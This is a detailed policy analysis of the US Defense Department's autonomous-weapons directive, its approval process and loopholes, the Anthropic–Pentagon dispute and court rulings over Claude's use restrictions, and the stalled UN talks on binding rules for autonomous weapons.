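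### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not the force they use is lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, and any system that is not a weapon. Among other standards, a covered weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more input from the operator. Designers must also use technology and data that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. The Pentagon therefore requires a form of explainability for its own weapons, although Human Rights Watch listed the United States among the states it blamed for weakening the UN text, which lost its reference to explainability.

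A weapon crosses the directive's autonomy threshold if it has any mode in which it is meant to select and engage targets by itself, and it then needs senior approval unless its intended use is exempt. Semi-autonomous weapons with no such mode do not need approval. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they target equipment, not people, and defend a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels are exempt on similar terms. The last exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which probably includes many jammers. The Phalanx gun, though highly autonomous, seems to be exempt from senior approval under the rule for crewed ships.

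These exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon. A commander would need specific approval before sending a base's supervised counter-drone gun to hunt vehicles across the front line. The office developing a weapon probably makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt. Under purchasing rules, the office is supposed to record its reasoning. A working group of officials can advise on the question, but only if a service or agency asks, and an office in a hurry may prefer not to.

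### Two rounds of approval

Before formal development, a weapon that is not exempt needs unanimous approval from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs unanimous approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

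In most programmes, formal development begins only after a review of the preliminary design, so engineers can build and fly early prototypes without any of these approvals. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it. A prototype therefore counts as fielded if troops take it to war, but not if they use it in an exercise.

In the first round, the officials examine the design and the plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everyone else, and that there is a realistic test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second round, they check for test results under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and for trained operators who understand the system's limits. Someone must also be monitoring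 for changes in the surroundings or the data that could make the weapon fail. This requirement suits learned recognition well because such changes, known as distribution shift, are one of its main weaknesses.

The directive gives no figure for an acceptable error rate or a minimum level of reliability, though the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum levels. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Three officials could therefore follow the directive and approve a weapon that wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 100, or reject one that wrongly attacks one in 10,000.

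A weapon must go through both rounds of approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. Nobody has defined "substantially" for a retrained model, so whether one needs new approval depends largely on how narrowly the officials wrote the original approval.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review afterwards. The rules on testing and legal review still apply, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has followed them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. Earlier laws give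 the Pentagon 30 days to explain changes in the directive to the defence committees, and require it to report to them each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

It is hard to know how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had waived it. After the 2023 revision, Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons were under review or had passed. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

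### The human in the loop

Defense Department Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe that American policy does, and officials have encouraged the belief. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Defense Department official cited the directive for the principle that a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version, which did not ban autonomous weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop."

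Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment, which people can exercise before launch. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must help decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but do not have to control it manually.

Some Pentagon leaders made the opposite mistake. According to an article in Lawfare, they saw the extra review as a bureaucratic barrier that effectively kept them from developing autonomous weapons. Because of these two mistakes, the public may believe in a safeguard that does not exist, and a programme office may abandon a defensive weapon that was exempt from the review.

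### One loitering munition

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition with two modes. In one, the operator picks a vehicle on a screen and the munition strikes it. In the other, the operator marks an area on a map and selects a type of rocket launcher, and a learned recogniser finds one without further help.

The munition is armed and guided, so the directive covers it. The hunting mode makes it autonomous, because a type of launcher is a class of target, not a specific group of targets. Its other mode does not exempt it from senior approval, and neither would a video link and an abort button, since supervision removes that requirement only in defensive uses. The Army therefore has to submit the munition for senior approval twice.

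Small changes to the design or the mission would alter the result:

| Version of the munition | Senior approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes only a vehicle that the operator has picked | No | It has no autonomous mode |
| Can also hunt for a type of vehicle | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Hunts while an operator watches and can abort | Yes | Supervision exempts only defensive uses |
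| Intercepts drones attacking a staffed base, under supervision | No | It defends the base against equipment |
| Does the same with nobody able to intervene | Yes | The defensive exemptions require supervision |
| Approved hunter, retrained on more pictures of the same vehicles | Probably not | The earlier approval probably still covers it |
| Approved hunter with a new class of target | Probably | Its intended targets have changed |

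The Army could avoid the senior review by leaving out the hunting mode. If a software update later added it, the munition would need approval as a modified version of a non-autonomous weapon. The munition would look the same, so outsiders couldn't tell that the mode had been added.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon leaves another way to avoid the review. It includes munitions that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view. The directive does not set a minimum probability. Suppose the seeker views one kilometre of road that has an average of one unrelated vehicle on it at any time. If traffic is random, the chance that no unrelated vehicle is in view is about 37%. At night, when the average falls to 0.1, the chance rises to about 90%. A crew that can attack only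 by day could say it had maximised the probability at 37%, even though the munition might then choose between the selected launcher and a passing lorry.

### The overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions needed an update but not a complete rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering for the new version, but had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter.

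There also seem to be no news reports of a finished update. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without publicising it. If it has changed the directive, it must tell the defence committees within 30 days, so some members of Congress could know before the public does. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex, so part of the new policy may never be public.

The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. Officials must remove unnecessary barriers to using AI, but also test it rigorously and keep commanders accountable. An official could cite these instructions to justify either shortening or strengthening the senior review.

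The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This definition could cause more trouble because it leaves unclear when corrective action must be possible. If each weapon must be correctable in flight, the requirement rules out munitions that nobody can contact after launch, which armed forces want for use under jamming, but nearly any weapon qualifies if corrections between missions are enough. The updated directive will need to specify which meaning applies.

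The update could also cover software that chooses targets but releases no weapon, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a planning tool such as Maven probably needs no senior review, even if a strike depends heavily on its output. Adding such software would address the riskier part of current practice, but the three officials would also have to review every significant change to systems that engineers update constantly.

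### New doctrine, a draft law and a new command

The military had already revised its targeting doctrine before Trump ordered the update. Officials approved the revision in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which cites Bloomberg's review of the document. A new chapter describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but the doctrine does not supply them.

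The change matters less for approvals than it may seem, because doctrine guides planners and does not authorise any particular weapon. The directive classes a weapon that starts attacks while a human monitors it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which still needs senior approval unless it is used for one of the exempt kinds of defence. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. A Phalanx in automatic mode does both, though officials may not count its older software as AI.

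Congress has begun to consider its own limits on autonomous weapons. In June, a Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill included a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Arms Control Today covered the committee's approval of the rules in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. They will become law only if both chambers agree on the same text and the President signs it.

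The effect of requiring human authority would depend largely on how the final law defined authority. If the definition included a commander's decision before launch, the law would allow most of what the directive allows. The requirement would still be harder to remove, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not an act of Congress.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the first deadlines. The Pentagon plans to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have a basic version of the command working by 1 October 2027. The new command needs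 legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command would have "service-like authorities", so it could probably buy weapons as well as direct their use. The directive requires the military services, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities to test autonomous weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit weapons for senior approval. It does not name the new command, which did not exist in 2023. Its general provisions cover all combatant commands, so the omission would not leave the new command free to field any weapon it chose. The update should still give the command the same duties by name, because its mission is to build uncrewed systems rapidly and cheaply, and its staff will have strong reasons to see approval as a delay.

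### The dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 governs the Pentagon and does not address what happens when a supplier forbids a use that officials might approve. That became a practical problem when the Pentagon tried to change its terms for using Claude, Anthropic's language model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

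American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, as it always had. By January 2026 its policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, among other things.

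Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail. The company also objected on principle, saying that dropping the limits would contradict its founding values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

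On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other vendors that had never raised them and would never have a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

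Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, while acknowledging that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies. He described the two exceptions as limits on broad kinds of use, not on operational decisions, in a statement reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. A formal designation followed on 3 March.

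Anthropic's limit was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets officials approve an autonomous weapon after review. But the two sides may have disagreed more about who should decide than about the technology. If Claude was too unreliable for the task, a weapon that depended on it should have failed the Pentagon's own tests. The Pentagon wanted to judge Claude's reliability itself, and to be free to change that judgement when the models improved.

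### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Lin issued an interim ruling for the company in March. In Washington, three appeals judges refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and Anthropic could keep working with other agencies.

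In August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had exceeded its authority under the procurement law involved. The government's conduct weakened its case. Days before it called Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security, and the department kept seeking a contract with it afterwards. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

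The Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions, but found that under the law before it, a company could be a supply-chain risk because of what it did, even if its intentions were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not the kind of danger the law was written for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

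The courts emphasised different stages of supplying a model. Lin found that once the Pentagon was running Claude, Anthropic could not see how it was used or enforce its policy by technical means. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery. Both can be true, because a supplier with no access to a model in service can still make the next version more likely to refuse a task, and the Pentagon might not find out until someone tried to use it for that task. This is an operational risk, but testers could check each new version for such refusals, and the same risk exists with every supplier that trains its own models.

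On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law meant for hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

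In early November Michael said that the Pentagon's networks still used models from other companies, including Google's, OpenAI's and Elon Musk's Grok, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" clause for all AI contracts, so these suppliers have probably accepted it or something close to it. But continued use does not show what exceptions or assurances their contracts contain.

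NSPM-11 has since made part of the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier that only writes a limit into a contract would not clearly break the rule against disabling systems, because the limit does not let it switch anything off, but Hegseth's clause already excludes such limits.

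### Who should set the limit

The government argues that it should decide by itself partly because voters elect the President, who commands the armed forces, but not a software company's executives. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and not to a technology company. Officials also see secret test results and intelligence that suppliers do not. They can approve a defensive weapon quickly when an enemy changes tactics, and they are accountable for the soldiers who die without it.

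The department currently writes the rule, decides which weapons it covers and can waive it. Michael, who wrote the memo justifying the designation of Anthropic, also holds one of the offices that must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. His job includes getting drones to troops quickly, though he may well judge each weapon fairly and has said there must be appropriate human judgment at every level. In November he told an audience that the American stockpile had grown to about 500,000 drones and that Ukraine expected to build at least eight million this year.

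Suppliers know things about their models that the Pentagon may not, including how the models fail. A company that believes its product is unsafe for a task has good reason not to sell it for that task, just as a manufacturer may refuse to certify an aircraft engine for a use it has not tested. In an analysis published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes a government that depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. This dependence gives the Pentagon a reason to reject suppliers' vetoes, but equally a reason to listen to their warnings.

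Company limits make poor general rules, though. Each supplier can set different ones and change them under commercial pressure or new owners. One company's refusal does not stop a weapon if three competitors will accept the work. It may only lead the Pentagon to build the weapon with a model whose maker has said less about its faults. A commander also needs to know before a mission what the software will refuse to do.

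Congress can make a rule that applies to every supplier and remains in force under the next defence secretary. The "any lawful use" clause permits only what the law allows, so an act prohibiting a certain kind of autonomous weapon would remove that use from every contract without the need to amend any of them. A prohibition in Directive 3000.09 might not have the same effect, because the directive is department policy and breaking it is not necessarily unlawful.

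The drawbacks are that Congress works slowly and often defines technology badly. A broad ban could prevent a ship from defending itself, and one with too many exceptions would change nothing. Congress would also have to regulate weapons whose test results are mostly secret. A fairly modest option is to put the directive's existing procedure into law, including both rounds of approval and the defensive exemptions, and to add an expiry date to waivers. Officials would still decide on individual weapons, and suppliers could still decline to sell, but a secretary could no longer abolish the review with a memo. Congress would still have to decide how much of what the Pentagon reports to it should be public.

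## Other national policies and the talks on binding rules

Few other governments publish anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09. Most say in general terms that people will stay in control of weapons, and explain what they mean only when diplomats argue over draft wording in Geneva. Nearly all accept some limits on autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether those limits should be legally binding, and several prefer definitions that would exclude their own weapons.

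### Where other governments draw the line

The United Kingdom says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but people can provide this by setting a weapon's operating limits in advance. News reports in 2026 said that Britain might let AI choose targets, but the 2022 policy already allows this if operators have set suitable limits. The public may well have understood the promise to mean that a person would pick each target.

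In 2022 France, Germany, the Netherlands and four other European states proposed to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. No army wants a weapon outside its own chain of command, so the ban would have barely restricted these states, and any significant limits would have come from the regulations.

News reports conflict on whether France and Germany want binding rules. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating them. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, which relies on the Guardian, says that France and Germany favoured a document with only political force, as did Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. In November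 2025 France and Germany joined a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted on behalf of 42 treaty parties, all of them ready to negotiate "an instrument". That word can mean either a treaty or a political document, which may explain the conflicting reports. A year later France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

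China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would buy. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol in November 2026 or were open to one. Two months earlier, according to a United Nations transcript, its delegate had asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Because Russia was blocking a protocol, China could sound open to one with little risk of being bound by it.

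Russia's delegate told the same September meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its own methods, which would make the requirement almost impossible to break. During the drafting, it proposed restoring a 2019 passage under which states would have to consider risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control and acquisition by terrorists, but would not have to give up any weapon.

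Israel holds that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to activate it. The radar-hunting Harpy can meet that standard, so Israel's stated policy fits the autonomous weapons it has built. India wants the expert group to keep deliberating and compare how states apply the agreed text. Its delegate warned against stigmatising new technology and letting other forums write parallel rules.

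Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol. Austria's delegate argued that without common rules, each government will interpret the law in its own way. Neither country is a leading maker of autonomous weapons, so they would give up less under one than Israel or the United States would.

Ukraine could lose more than any of these states from a badly drafted rule, because it is fighting a larger army and developing weapons that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua nevertheless lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one. In September, Ukraine's delegate said only that the principles of humanity and military necessity should form the minimum basis for future law. A ban that bound Ukraine but not Russia would make it much harder for Ukraine to maintain that support.

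### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how states design and use the others. Paragraphs 31 to 35 of the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted in September contain what remains of the prohibitions, then cover lawful use, control and human judgement.

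Drafters removed or weakened several of the prohibitions along the way. The table compares the main proposals with existing law.

| Proposed rule | What happened to it | Does it go beyond existing law? |
|---|---|---|
| No use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use | Kept, probably with softer wording | No |
| No use of systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Dropped | Probably not, but it would make the existing rule more specific |
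| No making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring of systems that nobody could use lawfully | Deleted by 3 September | Yes |
| Attacks only on objectives that are military by nature | Removed before September | Yes |
| No systems that target people | Not in the July draft | Yes |
| Control and human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons | Kept | Disputed |

The surviving prohibition repeats a rule that already binds every state. It is still useful for governments to confirm that the rule covers autonomous weapons, but manufacturers would not have to cancel any project that was already lawful.

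Delegations argued at length about how to phrase the prohibition. The draft of 3 September began "It is prohibited in all circumstances to use". Russia wanted "must not be used" and called the change stylistic, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, agreed that the change would not substantially alter the meaning, and Norway's delegate also thought the two versions nearly equivalent. But Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Cuba, Panama and Peru wanted to keep "prohibited" because the word marked the paragraph as part of the first tier. Russia seems to have got its wording, since the next day Türkiye included paragraphs 31 and 32 in a list of those that used "must". Brazil complained a week later that the GGE had diluted the clear language on prohibitions.

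The deleted rule on unpredictable weapons would have mattered most for machine-learned targeting. The ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot limit, and that this may cover systems that keep learning after activation in ways their users cannot understand or predict. On that view, the deletion did not change anyone's obligations, but it left critics without agreed text to cite when a government fields a recogniser whose failures it cannot anticipate.

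The deleted rule on making and transferring weapons would have added more to existing law. The law of war forbids the use of an indiscriminate weapon, but it does not generally forbid a state to build, store or sell one. Treaties on particular weapons, such as the 1997 landmine treaty, do forbid these acts for the weapons they cover. Germany's delegate deeply regretted the deletion and said that these issues remained an integral part of future negotiations. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and Sri Lanka also objected or expressed concern.

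Norway's delegate concluded that states still had to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy. The elements describe autonomous weapons in some detail but rule out only those that no state could lawfully use anyway.

### How Türkiye agreed without accepting new duties

On the afternoon before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record that Türkiye would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations. She said that wherever the text used "must", including in paragraphs 31, 32 and 34, it reflected only existing duties and applied to each state only as far as that state was already bound. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it would not accept rules from that treaty merely because the elements repeated them.

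According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate also said that accepting the wording did not mean acknowledging it as settled customary law. Customary law binds all states because states generally follow it and believe they are legally required to. Lawyers look for evidence of that belief in what governments say, and they could cite a text that 128 treaty parties adopted without objection. Türkiye's statement makes the text weaker evidence, at least against Türkiye.

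The statement freed Türkiye from few obligations. Lawyers widely regard the ban on indiscriminate weapons as customary law, so it binds Türkiye whatever the elements contain. The statement has more effect on legal reviews and human control, where the customary rules are less certain.

Türkiye went further, saying that the GGE's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, and that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. Austria, Mexico and many others joined the same consensus because they considered the elements a basis for negotiating a treaty. Both sides could accept the text because it left open whether it would serve that purpose.

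### The November review conference

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had already asked for more. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the treaty parties to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December, 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In October 2026, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in A News. The votes show that the opponents are isolated, but the resolutions cannot oblige any state to negotiate.

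The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines on a five-year timetable. In September its delegate had defended a longer process, saying that experts needed more sessions and specialised subgroups to work out how existing law applies. That work does remain, but five years is a long time when engineers can retrain the technology in days.

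Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, IBTimes UK reported, citing the news agency DPA. The dispute went back to at least August, when Russia accepted the rules for the last GGE session only on condition that non-governmental and regional bodies did not accuse states or politicise the work. Delegations had to continue in informal meetings. On the Thursday, Russia asked for more changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics.

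The informal format also caused problems. Antena 3 reported that on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president over the exclusion of several non-member states from the negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith, while the American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept.

Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the conference, Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The GGE has two years to write it and recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to binding rules was still open. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but could have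 been much worse (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

The verb in the mandate matters less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Russia, that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty in 2024. The Geneva mandate, however, refers only to an instrument, not a convention, so a government that dislikes a draft in 2028 can refuse to make it binding without going back on anything it agreed to.

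This result was predictable. A year earlier, Liu (2025) had warned in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026. The new mandate improves slightly on the old one because the GGE now has to write the instrument rather than only formulate elements of one.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and it clearly does. A new treaty could do harm if states weakened existing duties during negotiations, or if a list of banned systems led commanders to think that everything else was allowed.

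But states have often written special rules for weapons that general law already covered. An American delegate made this point, perhaps unintentionally, when Russia wanted the elements to describe the law of war as applying regardless of technology. The delegate objected that some rules do depend on the technology, citing the CCW's own protocols on mines, booby traps and incendiary weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria has likewise cited the cluster munitions treaty as a case in which states added to the law to address humanitarian concerns.

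The opponents also concede that the general rules leave questions open. In September the United States wanted further work on how those rules apply to autonomous weapons and on when a modified system needs a new review. If governments need several more years to agree on what the law requires, a commander can hardly be expected to work it out alone before a mission. Existing law is therefore a strong argument against new rules that only repeat it, but a weak one against rules that answer open questions, such as whether a weapon may search for people at all and how old an operator's assessment of a target may be.

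### Cheating and verification

Governments also fear that a rival would sign a treaty and secretly break it. How much this matters depends on what the treaty bans. Indiscriminate weapons have little military use, so a state loses almost nothing by giving them up, even if its enemy keeps them. But it might lose a great deal by giving up munitions that can find soldiers despite jamming. Fear of cheating is therefore a better argument against a ban on targeting people than against a ban on unpredictable weapons.

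A treaty can reduce this risk by, for example, allowing parties to withdraw at short notice or taking effect only after certain states have joined. But easy withdrawal makes the rule least dependable when war is likely, and requiring certain states to join lets any one of them keep the treaty from taking effect.

Compliance with binding rules would be harder to verify than compliance with most weapons treaties. Inspectors can count missiles and analyse chemicals, but they cannot see a hunting mode, which a software update can add overnight. Inspecting the code would help only if the inspectors knew that the same code was running in the field. Türkiye's statement shows how governments would respond to a request to see the code.

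Inspectors could instead examine the records of past strikes. If a share *v* of strikes broke the rule and they checked *n* records at random, then:

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*

If 2% of strikes are in violation, checking 100 records gives about an 87% chance of finding at least one violation. If the force had removed nine out of ten of the incriminating records beforehand, the chance would fall to about 18%. Sampling therefore works much better against carelessness than against deliberate cheating. Sealing each record at launch and sending a copy abroad would make removal harder, but few armies would agree to that in wartime.

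A rule about what a weapon can target is easier to police than one about how its users supervise it, which is a practical reason to have both tiers. Investigators who recover an unexploded munition may be able to tell that its software looks for people, since a recogniser must have a class for them. They will rarely learn from the munition how large an area the commander allowed it to search.

Rules can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. Nobody inspects armies to confirm that they spare the wounded, and soldiers sometimes kill them, yet governments do not propose to repeal the protection. The rule still shapes training and lets courts punish violations. But governments cannot safely rely on a rival's compliance for their security when they have no way to check it.

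### A treaty without the major powers

The CCW makes decisions by consensus, which gives supporters of a treaty a reason to negotiate elsewhere. Bot Mutiny, summarising the Guardian, reports that the convention has produced no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. However, its parties agreed a protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war in 2003. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider another forum.

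Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate, just over half of the 128. But the conference would probably have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so Russia could block it there instead.

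Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW often point to landmines. When CCW states failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, which they signed in December 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, and states adopted that ban in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

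The landmine ban achieved a good deal even though some countries did not join. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made anti-personnel mines have stopped. The United States stayed out of the ban but barely used the mines for three decades. In 2011 it backed a CCW protocol on cluster munitions that was weaker than the 2008 ban on those weapons. Supporters of the 2008 ban defeated the protocol because they feared it would make cluster munitions acceptable again.

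Both bans have come under strain since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Over the following winter, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty. For about 25 years these bans restrained governments that felt fairly safe, but several governments abandoned them when they no longer felt safe.

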